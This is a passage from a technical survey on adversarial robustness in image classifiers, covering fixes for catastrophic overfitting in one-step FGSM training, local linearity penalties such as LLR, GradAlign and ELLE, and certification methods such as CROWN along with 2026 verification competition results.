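Kim and colleagues choose a step size for each image by testing several points along the FGSM step and training on the first one that the network misclassifies. If it misclassifies none of them, they use the full step. The attack needs only one gradient, but each point tested takes another forward pass.

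SORA instead uses gradients that training already computes. One-step training computes a loss gradient at the starting point to choose the perturbation δ. When it updates the weights, it runs a backward pass at the perturbed image, and extending that pass to the input gives a second gradient. Teymourian and colleagues define a warning signal, PertAlign, as the cosine between the two:

PertAlign = cos(∇L(x + η), ∇L(x + η + δ)),

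where η is the random start. A value near 1 means that the gradient's direction barely changes over the step. For a small step of size α along the sign vector p, they show that

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2)‖h‖²,

where h is the part of Hp/‖g‖ at right angles to g, and g and H are the gradient and Hessian at the starting point. In FGSM training on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Gradient alignment began to fall at the same time, but computing it takes an extra backward pass.

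The cosine doesn't say where along the step the loss peaks. To estimate this, SORA compares the slope along p at the two ends. The slope is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the perturbed image, where g′ is the second gradient. If the loss is quadratic along the step, its slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

For example, suppose that after a step of 8 grey levels the slope is −0.6 times its starting value. The quadratic then peaks at 8/1.6 = 5 grey levels, so the full step overshoots the peak. If the slope has increased instead, the quadratic keeps rising, so the longest step allowed is best.

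In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, and caps α* at 2ε. It averages the slope ratio over recent batches and uses that average for the next batch, so the estimate comes from other images and slightly older weights. Each input value moves by its own random amount between 0 and α*. When ε is 8 grey levels, α* falls below the cap only if the average slope ratio is under about 0.68.

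On CIFAR-10 the ratio almost never falls that low. SORA uses its longest steps nearly throughout training, so its results there barely test the effect of adapting the step size. Its accuracy under PGD-10 is close to N-FGSM's at radii of 4, 8 and 12 grey levels. At 16, SORA has lower accuracy under PGD-10 than N-FGSM (27.1% against 29.2%) but higher clean accuracy (67.7% against 61.2%).

The adaptive step matters more on PathMNIST, where removing it lowered SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%. Replacing the random amounts with equal ones changed the accuracy by only 0.2 points, although the random start still supplied some variety. Under AutoAttack, SORA reached 35.5% on PathMNIST, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.4% for FGSM. Its lead over N-FGSM was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 18.6% against 15.5%.

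The comparison on PathMNIST favours SORA because Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to choose two of SORA's settings, while the other methods mostly kept settings recommended for CIFAR. A search over N-FGSM's settings raised its accuracy under PGD-10 to 37.1%, and a method that penalises nonlinearity reached 44.2%. SORA is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the constant in the numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced its PathMNIST accuracy to 19.9%.

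### Weight drift

To study how the network's weights moved during the collapse, Pan saved them every 100 batches while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Each checkpoint also included the weights' exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence. The collapse happened between two consecutive checkpoints.

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
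| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between training-attack and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Over the same period, a network with the averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD-10.

Pan then recomputed the training attack at points along straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout. On lines that ended at collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, with most of the drop past the halfway point. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the training loss is almost flat in this direction, so gradient descent barely pushes the weights back and they can drift out of the robust region.

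The loss may be less flat than it appears from the 7.5% change. Pan trained with label smoothing, which here spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over the ten classes. This keeps the loss above about 1.44 for any weights. If the measured loss includes smoothing, a change of 7.5% in the total is a much larger percentage of the part that training can reduce.

About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Images with the smallest logit gaps tended to fail first, and the order was similar in a second training run.

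### Do the two explanations conflict?

The geometric explanation describes how the loss changes with the input, while Pan's describes how it changes with the weights. The geometric explanation largely accounts for the flat path that Pan measured. As the weights approach collapse, the worst loss in each neighbourhood rises, but the training loss includes only the damage from one-step perturbations, which increasingly miss the worst points. Consistent with this, Pan found that the cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

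The explanations differ on what moves the weights. In arguing for averaging, Pan assumes that the weights drift randomly, with no persistent direction, so much of the drift cancels in the average. But Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where a persistent bias eventually moves the average too. The geometric explanation would predict such a bias, since every update lowers the loss where the single step lands. So for plain FGSM, the evidence favours a persistent bias over random drift, and the flat path helps to explain why training doesn't reverse the movement.

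### Resetting the weights

Pan's repair uses the averaged weights as a backup. After every epoch, it measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If the accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far, the repair replaces the current weights with their average. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. The accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but it dipped by at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse.

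Resetting does not prevent plain FGSM training from failing, because the average deteriorates as well. Pan instead applies resetting to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did, and these averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Multi-step training with weight averaging reached 50.49% but took roughly twice as long.

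Only one of the four runs triggered any resets. The resets clearly helped that run, which ended with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 7.9% when Pan raised the reset threshold to 10 points and the first reset came an epoch later. Another run survived without a reset, although its counterpart with the same random seed had collapsed. Pan notes that small changes to the procedure can alter which runs collapse, and that four survivals out of four are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

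## Can training make a network linear over a larger neighbourhood?

One-step training fails when the loss curves so sharply near an image that a single gradient step no longer finds a damaging perturbation. The repairs in the previous section change the perturbation or restore earlier weights. A more direct approach is to add a term to the training loss that penalizes nonlinearity around the training images. If the penalty works, one or two gradient steps are enough to find a perturbation close to the worst one.

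### The local linearity regulariser

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* builds its penalty from γ, the largest absolute linearisation error of the loss in the neighbourhood. The reason for penalising γ is a bound that holds for every perturbation δ in the neighbourhood:

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The bound follows from the triangle inequality, because the change in loss is the linear prediction δ·∇L(x) plus a linearisation error whose absolute value is at most γ by definition.

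The loss therefore stays nearly constant if both the predicted change and γ are small, and the local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both. The full training loss is

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇L(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearisation error, and λ and μ are constants. Each update has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the clean image.
2. Start from a random perturbation and take a few projected gradient steps that raise the linearisation error, instead of the loss as in PGD.
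3. Use the resulting perturbation as δ* and update the weights to lower the full training loss.

Training this way doesn't guarantee that the loss stays low. The search can miss the largest error. The last term also penalises the predicted change only at δ*, and the largest predicted change in an ℓ∞ neighbourhood is ε‖∇L(x)‖₁, which can be larger.

Penalising γ alone limits the gradient, because cross-entropy is curved even where the logits are linear. In the two-class example from the first section, the logits followed their linear prediction exactly, but the loss rose by over 0.4 more than predicted. Training can reduce that error by making the logits move less or by raising the probability of the correct class, and both shrink the loss gradient. Adding the explicit gradient term still helps, and on ImageNet it raised robust accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%.

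In 2019 this was the best ImageNet result at an ℓ∞ radius of 4 grey levels (4/255). The researchers trained ResNet-152 networks on 128 TPU cores and attacked 1,000 test images.

| Training method | Search steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 36 hours |
| LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 7 hours |

The fivefold speed-up is relative to an unusually long search. FGSM training of a smaller ResNet later worked at the same radius with a single step (see the previous section). The gain in robustness also disappeared at 16 grey levels, where both methods had a robust accuracy of about 6% and LLR had lower clean accuracy (51.2% against 64.1%).

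On CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels, a network trained with a two-step LLR search reached 44.5% accuracy under attack, while one trained with two-step adversarial training ended at zero. The best LLR network reached 52.8%, but its training used 15 steps. Its advantage over adversarial training depended on the attack. Under an attack that targeted the closest wrong class, the adversarially trained network was slightly ahead, at 55.3% against 55.0%. Attacking every wrong class in turn lowered the adversarially trained network to 49.8% and the LLR network to 52.8%. The researchers did not run this stronger attack on ImageNet, where it would have to cover 1,000 classes.

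### Penalising changes in the gradient

Linearisation error arises because the gradient changes across the neighbourhood, so a penalty can also target that change directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this in 2019 with curvature regularisation, or CURE. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, give its penalty as

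‖∇L(x) − ∇L(x + δ)‖₂,

where δ is the FGSM perturbation. For a short step the difference is approximately Hδ, with H the Hessian, so two gradients are enough to estimate the curvature along δ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose this direction because they had found the curvature to be highest along the gradient. When the LLR researchers retrained CURE on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture as their best network, it reached 45.5% under their strongest attack.

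GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion developed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, compares only the directions of two gradients. Its penalty is

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where η is a random perturbation in the neighbourhood. Training adds this to the loss on FGSM perturbations. A network can lower CURE's penalty by shrinking its gradients everywhere, but that leaves GradAlign's penalty unchanged.

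The cosine also misses some nonlinearity in the loss. In a two-class network with exactly linear logits, the loss gradient changes in length but not in direction, so GradAlign's penalty is zero even though γ is nonzero. This does not matter for FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented collapse even at a radius of 32 grey levels, and in another test it did so over 200 epochs.

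CURE, GradAlign and LLR all include an input gradient in the training loss. To update the weights, the software has to differentiate this gradient with a backward pass through the previous backward pass. This double backpropagation makes FGSM training with GradAlign about three times slower than FGSM training alone.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, used a penalty like LLR's but shortened its search to a single step. They also stopped the training loss from approaching zero. With both changes, their CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8 grey levels, compared with 44.1% for GradAlign and 46.4% for a ten-step method called TRADES. They report that training took 3% as long as ten-step training, but they trained for 30 epochs rather than 100. Per epoch, their method took 11% as long as TRADES.

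### A penalty without input gradients

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid double backpropagation by testing linearity with loss values alone. If a function is linear along a line segment, its value at any point between the ends is a weighted average of its values at the ends. Their penalty, ELLE, checks this at random:

1. Choose two random points a and b in the neighbourhood and a random fraction α between 0 and 1.
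2. Compute the loss at a, at b, and at the point c = (1 − α)a + αb.
3. Penalise the squared difference (L(c) − (1 − α)L(a) − αL(b))².

On the toy network from the first section, with a = 0, b = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the values at the ends are 0 and 0.4, so a linear function would be 0.2 in the middle. The true value there is 0.8, which gives a penalty of 0.36. The test detects the kink at 0.4 even though the second derivative is zero on both sides of it. For a smooth loss and a short segment, the difference before squaring is approximately

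−(α(1 − α)/2)(b − a)ᵀH(b − a),

so ELLE penalises curvature along random lines.

ELLE's three extra forward passes use more memory but add little time. On one graphics processor, 30 epochs of CIFAR-10 training took 5.1 minutes with FGSM alone, 6.3 with ELLE and 15.9 with GradAlign. An adaptive version, ELLE-A, starts with no penalty. When the linearity error exceeds its past average by more than two standard deviations, ELLE-A applies the full penalty and then lets it decay.

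Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the penalties on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. Their version of LLR used a random perturbation instead of searching for the worst one, so it is weaker than the original.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, 8 grey levels | Robust accuracy, 16 grey levels | Clean accuracy, 16 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, random perturbation | 42.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% |
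| CURE | 43.6% | 18.3% | 52.5% |
| GradAlign | 44.7% | 17.5% | 44.4% |
| ELLE | 42.8% | 18.3% | 59.7% |
| ELLE-A | 44.3% | 18.0% | 59.2% |
| PGD-10 | 47.0% | 24.8% | 59.6% |

The penalties give similar robust accuracy, so ELLE's main advantages are its speed and its higher clean accuracy at the larger radius. PGD-10 beats the best penalty by 2.3 percentage points at 8 grey levels and by 6.5 at 16, so preventing collapse is not enough to make one-step training as good as multi-step training.

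ELLE also prevented collapse at a radius of 26 grey levels. In a wide ResNet trained for 200 epochs, accuracy under a 20-step attack was 14.3% with ELLE and zero with N-FGSM, the noise-based method from the previous section. However, a classifier that gives every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the ELLE network has little useful robustness. The penalty can do slight harm at small radii. On ImageNet at 2 grey levels, ELLE-A reached 41.5%, compared with 42.6% for FGSM alone. At 8 grey levels, where FGSM training collapsed, ELLE-A reached 12.4% and FGSM 5.2%.

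Robust accuracy has since risen well above these figures. By 2024 the leading networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that relies mainly on AutoAttack, had passed 70% on CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels and reached about 60% on ImageNet at 4 grey levels. Most of the progress came from multi-step adversarial training with larger networks and more varied training data, not from linearity penalties. Small networks have improved less. The ResNet-18 that Pan trained in 2026 with multi-step attacks and weight averaging reached 50.5% on CIFAR-10.

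### Enlarging the region where a ReLU network is exactly linear

Lee and colleagues pursue the stricter goal of enlarging the linear region around each training image x. The ℓ2 distance from x to the region's edge is the smallest |h(x)|/‖∇h(x)‖ over all units, where h is a unit's input (see the first section). Maximising this distance directly is difficult, partly because it depends on only one unit at a time.

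Their solution starts from the fact that doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias doubles both |h| and the gradient's length, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Training can therefore aim for an |h| of at least 1 and shorten the gradient. For each unit, the penalty is

‖∇h(x)‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |h(x)|),

where C is a constant. A unit with |h| = 1 and a gradient of length 5 switches at a distance of 0.2, and shortening the gradient to 2 moves the switching point out to 0.5. The formula resembles the one that support vector machines use to place a class boundary far from the data. Here the boundary is the surface where a unit switches on or off. Lee and colleagues add up the penalty over a chosen percentage of the units with the highest values, so each update moves many edges.

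The penalty requires the input gradient of every unit, and computing each one with a separate backward pass would take far too long. Lee and colleagues instead fix the on/off pattern, which makes the network linear, and run one forward pass for each input coordinate. Each pass gives the derivatives of all units with respect to that coordinate, and the passes can run in parallel. For large images, a random sample of coordinates gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty when the penalty covers all units. This made the method practical for a residual network on colour images of 299 by 299 pixels.

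The penalty doesn't use the labels. A larger linear region doesn't by itself make a network robust. For example, the function 100t is linear everywhere but very sensitive to t. Lee and colleagues wanted stable gradients, partly because unstable ones make explanations such as saliency maps unreliable. A saliency map that displays the gradient is the same at every point in a linear region.

### Are adversarially trained networks more linear?

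Multi-step adversarial training also reduces γ, as the previous section showed, even though it contains no linearity penalty. Roth and colleagues measured the length of the linearisation error in the last hidden layer of a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network for perturbations of growing size. Up to about the radius used in training, the error was far smaller in the adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one, along both random and adversarial directions.

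Szymkowiak and colleagues reached a different conclusion using ResNet-50 encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 radii from 0.03 to 5. At 10% tolerance, the median departure scale along random directions was 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels, compared with 0.23 for an encoder without adversarial training. At 50% tolerance, it was 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 1.03 without adversarial training. Over the same range of training radii, the root-mean-square length of the linear prediction shrank about 41-fold.

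Both findings can hold because Roth and colleagues measured the error itself, while the departure scale depends on the error relative to the prediction. Suppose an ordinary encoder's embedding is predicted to move 40 units per grey level and a robust encoder's is predicted to move 1 unit. Suppose also that, in both, the error as a share of the prediction grows by 50 percentage points per grey level.

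| Perturbation (grey levels) | Ordinary: prediction | Ordinary: error | Robust: prediction | Robust: error | Relative error in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The robust encoder's linear prediction becomes inaccurate at exactly the same distance as the ordinary encoder's, although the robust encoder looks almost perfectly linear by comparison on a plot of absolute errors.

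Absolute errors in an embedding also depend on its overall scale. Halving every entry of the last hidden layer and doubling the weights that follow it leaves the logits and departure scales unchanged but halves the error that Roth and colleagues measured. It would also cut the mean squared prediction to a quarter, so part of the 1,700-fold reduction could reflect smaller embeddings instead of greater robustness.

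Some evidence points to a longer relative range. Roth and colleagues added noise to test images and found that more ReLU units kept their on/off state in adversarially trained networks. This measure doesn't depend on the output's scale. They found no such difference around random inputs. The type of adversarial training matters too. With ℓ∞ training, the ResNet-50's median departure scale rose from 0.23 grey levels to 0.46, 0.43 and 0.38 at training radii of 1, 2 and 4 grey levels, but fell to 0.09 at a radius of 8.

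The direction of the perturbation may explain some of the remaining disagreement. These departure scales were measured in random directions, whereas Roth and colleagues also tested adversarial ones. The comparison of two Swin transformers in the third section suggested that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature relative to the gradient in the most curved direction but changes it little in random directions. Szymkowiak and colleagues did not test networks trained with LLR, CURE, GradAlign or ELLE, so their results don't show whether an explicit linearity penalty would lengthen the relative range.

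### Which error matters?

Keeping a loss low depends on the absolute error, as noted in the third section. In the LLR bound, for example, γ can be large compared with the predicted change without harm if both are small. Roth and colleagues' measurements support using the gradient for this purpose. The measurements are weaker evidence for the group's other conclusion, that the Jacobian stays nearly constant up to the training radius, because a very small Jacobian can change several-fold and still cause only a small absolute error.

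The ℓ2-trained encoders are no better than ordinary ones for estimating or comparing the sizes of effects, which depends on the relative error. In the median image, a perturbation of one grey level exceeds their 50% tolerance. DeepFool, which relies on the predicted size of each step, has the same difficulty with them. When its first step was longer than the departure scale along its direction, it almost never changed the label.

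Comparing the Jacobians of two networks can also exaggerate the difference in their robustness. In the encoder trained at the largest ℓ2 radius, the median size ratio peaked at 658 for random perturbations of 37 grey levels, so the embedding moved about 26 times as far as its Jacobian predicted. That prediction was about 41 times smaller than the ordinary encoder's, so the robust encoder's embedding moved roughly 60% as far as the ordinary encoder's Jacobian predicts for the ordinary encoder's embedding.

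## Can the response be bounded over the whole neighbourhood?

The encoder trained at the largest ℓ2 radius moved about 26 times as far as its Jacobian predicted, and the Jacobian at the image alone isn't enough to detect this discrepancy. A guarantee requires an upper bound on the true response over the whole neighbourhood. Attacks such as PGD don't provide one, because they give only a lower bound on the worst loss.

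A certificate overestimates the worst damage that a perturbation in the neighbourhood can do. If the label holds even under this overestimate, no perturbation in the neighbourhood can change it. If it doesn't hold, the result is inconclusive, because the true damage may be smaller. Finding the exact worst case is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general, so practical methods accept some overestimation to save time (Tang, 2022, *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*).

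### Two straight lines around each ReLU

The most successful certificates use linear relaxation. Suppose that a ReLU unit's input z stays between l and u over the whole neighbourhood. If l is at least 0 the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0 it is always off, so in both cases it is exactly linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit may switch. The ReLU then lies below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends,

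ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and above the line az for any slope a between 0 and 1. The upper line is farthest from the ReLU at the kink, z = 0, where the gap is

−lu/(u − l).

The gap depends on the radius through l and u. If the unit's input is c at the centre and can move by h in either direction, then l = c − h and u = c + h. The gap is zero until h reaches |c|. Beyond that it is (h² − c²)/(2h), which grows with h and approaches h/2. For a first-layer unit with weights w and an ℓ∞ radius of ε, h is ε‖w‖₁, so once the unit can switch, doubling the radius at least doubles its gap.

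### From single units to the output

CROWN, a 2018 algorithm, combines these lines by working backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it does the following:

1. Write the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations.
2. Replace each activation that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
3. Repeat this for each earlier layer, until only a linear function of the network's input remains.
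4. Maximise that function over the neighbourhood.

The last step applies the dual-norm formula from the second section to a linear function that lies above the output throughout the neighbourhood. This gives a guaranteed upper bound on the output, whereas applying the formula to the gradient gives a prediction. Running the same procedure on each unit's input gives the ranges l and u for units in later layers.

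The toy network f(t) = 2t − 3·ReLU(t − 0.4) + 4·ReLU(t − 1.4) has a true maximum of 1.6 over the neighbourhood from −2 to 2. The first unit's input runs from −2.4 to 1.6, and the second's from −3.4 to 0.6. The second unit has a positive coefficient, so it needs its upper line, 0.15(t + 2). The first has a negative coefficient and needs a lower line, a(t − 0.4). Therefore

f(t) ≤ 2t − 3a(t − 0.4) + 0.6(t + 2).

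| Slope a of the lower line | Linear function above f | Its maximum over −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6t + 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 2.4 − 0.4t | 3.2 |
| about 0.87 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the slope that gives the tightest bound without risking a false guarantee. α-CROWN does this with gradient steps. The linear prediction at t = 0 has a maximum of 4 here, which is above the true maximum, but it isn't a bound because it can also be too low. At a radius of 10, its maximum is 20, below the true maximum of 25.6.

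Interval bound propagation is simpler and needs less compute because it passes only a lower and an upper bound for each unit from layer to layer. On the toy network it gives an upper bound of 4 − 0 + 2.4 = 6.4, which combines the value of 2t at t = 2 with a first unit that is off, although no single t produces both.

### How the gaps add up

Tang analyses the case where each unit's lower line is parallel to its upper line. In this case, the error of the final bound is at most the sum of the units' gaps, each multiplied by the absolute value of the coefficient that links that unit to the output. On the toy network the gaps are 0.96 and 0.51, so the error is at most 3 × 0.96 + 4 × 0.51 = 4.92. The bound computed with parallel lines is 4.48, and its error is 2.88.

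In a deep network, loose bounds in an early layer also widen the ranges [l, u] in the next. This enlarges the gaps there, and some units that can't switch have to be treated as if they could. Training that enlarges linear regions should make a network easier to verify, since fewer units can switch in a given neighbourhood.

Tang also gives an example in which the error grows without limit or vanishes as layers are added, depending on the size of the weights. All the weights are positive and equal, so every unit after the first layer is always on. Each further layer multiplies the error and the output by the same factor, so the relative error stays constant, and the example is weak evidence about the effect of depth. Tang's more surprising construction shows that following the lines back to the input can give a much worse bound than stopping at an intermediate layer and using the intervals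 there.

### Splitting the problem

A verifier can tighten a bound by dividing the neighbourhood and bounding each part separately. Splitting the toy problem at t = 0.4 is enough to make the bound exact. To the left, both units are off and f(t) = 2t, with a maximum of 0.8. To the right, the first unit is on and the second unit's input runs only from −1 to 0.6, so its upper line is 0.375(t − 0.4). The bound becomes

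2t − 3(t − 0.4) + 1.5(t − 0.4) = 0.5t + 0.6,

which reaches 1.6 at t = 2. The second unit can still switch, but its upper line touches the ReLU at the point that matters.

Branch and bound computes a bound for each part, discards the parts where the bound proves the property, splits the rest, and repeats. With few inputs, a verifier can halve the range of one input at a time. An image has too many inputs for that, so verifiers instead split on ReLU units, assuming that a unit is on in one subproblem and off in the other. β-CROWN, a later member of the family, builds these assumptions into the bound.

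The computation required can grow exponentially, because C units that might switch have up to 2^C combinations of on and off. The same number limits the count of linear regions in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm. Most verification runs check far fewer combinations, because one good bound can settle many at once.

The latest annual competition for verifiers gives some idea of how much splitting helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, and for α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound and won the competition.

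| Task | Inputs | Properties proved by SuperSimple | Properties proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 161 | 418 |
| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 120 | 121 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 0 | 127 |

The malware networks hardly need splitting. The comparison exaggerates the value of splitting on CIFAR-100, because the organisers of that task had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

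*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of subproblems by reusing bounds that failed to prove the whole property. Suppose we want to prove that the toy function stays below 2. The best single bound, 2.24, is too high. But the line 2.6t + 1.2 is below 2 when t is below 0.3, and the line 2.4 − 0.4t is below 2 when t is above 1. That leaves only the interval from 0.3 to 1, where a new relaxation gives a bound of 0.8 and completes the proof without a split.

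The full version of this method cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million on a set of stability problems for a neural network controller, and from 7.2 million to 1.5 million on ACAS Xu. On a harder problem involving a controller for a simulated drone, α,β-CROWN reached the three-day time limit without clipping, but finished in 22 hours with it, after 1.1 billion subproblems.

### Bounds from local Lipschitz constants

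If a network has a local Lipschitz constant L in a neighbourhood, its output changes between any two points there by at most L times the distance between them. If L applies to the gap m between two logits, no perturbation that stays in the neighbourhood and is shorter than m/L can close that gap. This is the distance estimate from the second section, with the gradient's length replaced by a bound that holds throughout the neighbourhood.

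The limit has to hold out to the distance it certifies, but using a larger neighbourhood can weaken the guarantee. For example, suppose the gap is 6.9, and L is 12 within a radius of 0.5 and 20 within a radius of 1. The first constant certifies the full 0.5, since 6.9/12 is more than 0.5. The second certifies only 6.9/20, or about 0.35.

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard. The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, mentioned in the second section, is an upper bound but ignores where the input is. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, use the location. Their method handles one layer at a time:

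1. Bound how far each unit's input can move from its value at the centre of the neighbourhood.
2. Use this range to limit the slope of the unit's activation function. A ReLU that can't switch has a slope of exactly 0 or 1.
3. Combine these limits with the weights in a small matrix optimisation problem, and pass the resulting matrix to the next layer.

The computing time grows linearly with the number of layers. In experiments on fully connected networks, the bounds were much tighter than bounds that hold for all inputs, and they approached the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the neighbourhood shrank. This convergence is expected for a ReLU network, because a small enough neighbourhood lies inside one linear region.

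A calculation on the toy network shows how this kind of bound compares with linear relaxation. The slope is 2 − 3s₁ + 4s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are 0 or 1 for units that can't switch and any value from 0 to 1 for units that can. Multiplying the largest possible slope by the radius gives a bound on f.

| Radius around t = 0 | True maximum | Linear prediction | Bound from slope limits | Best bound from linear relaxation |
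|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 12 | 2.24 |

The slope bound jumps at radius 1.5 because the second unit can switch on there. The calculation then allows a slope of 6, which would require the second unit to be on while the first is off. Xu and Sivaranjani's optimisation accounts for more of the dependence between units, but a Lipschitz constant still applies the steepest slope at every point and in every direction.

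### Bounds from curvature

A limit on the slope doesn't show that the linear prediction is accurate. That requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes. If the gradient of m changes by at most M per unit of distance throughout the neighbourhood, the linearisation error for a perturbation of length r is at most Mr²/2. A perturbation of length r can then lower the gap by at most

‖∇m‖r + Mr²/2,

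and a step of length r straight down the gradient must lower it by at least ‖∇m‖r − Mr²/2.

The true distance to the decision boundary lies between these two limits. In the two-class example from the second section, the gap is 6.9 and its gradient has length 10, so the linear estimate of the distance is 0.69. If M is 5, no perturbation shorter than 0.60 can change the label, but some perturbation of length 0.89 can. If M is 100, the lower limit falls to 0.28, and the upper limit no longer shows that any perturbation can change the label.

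ReLU networks have no finite M, because their gradient jumps at region edges. Smooth networks have a finite M over a bounded neighbourhood, but it is hard to bound for the same reason the slope is. Combining separate bounds for each layer assumes that every layer reaches its worst case at the same point.

### What current verifiers can handle

In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 properties, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

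The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for it, but these covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, so parameter count alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Two CIFAR-100 image networks with up to 3.8 million parameters were harder. Within 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN found proofs for 127 of 200 images and counterexamples for 33.

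Transformers are much harder to verify, partly because attention needs its own relaxation. The competition's two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 had only two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. At an ℓ∞ radius of one grey level, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 images robust. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200. However, the organisers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would rarely be detected on this task. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other tasks.

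An error in the program that computes a guarantee can make the guarantee wrong. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on one of the tasks, which contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. Rounding can also undermine a guarantee, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues therefore warn that a counterexample very close to a property's limit can be valid or invalid depending on the details of the computation.

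### Certified and attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The competition report gives certified accuracy for six convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image for 10,000 images per network. The last column adds the images on which it ran out of time, since some of these may also be robust.

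| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
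| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

The uncertain share is smaller at 8 grey levels than at 2, even though linear relaxation gets looser as the radius grows. Each radius was tested on networks trained for it. Training for the larger radius appears to have produced networks that are easier to verify, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

For a single network, the gap between attacked and certified accuracy is zero at radius zero, where both equal clean accuracy. As the radius grows, more units can switch, the bounds loosen, and the gap widens. At very large radii it closes again, because attacks succeed on nearly every image and almost none can be certified. These results don't include measurements of one network at several radii, so they don't show how quickly its gap widens.

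The gap also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues report verified accuracy and an upper bound on robust accuracy for several adversarially trained networks. The two figures are 76.0% and 76.5% for a small MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, and 51.5% and 65.0% for one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of only 2 grey levels.

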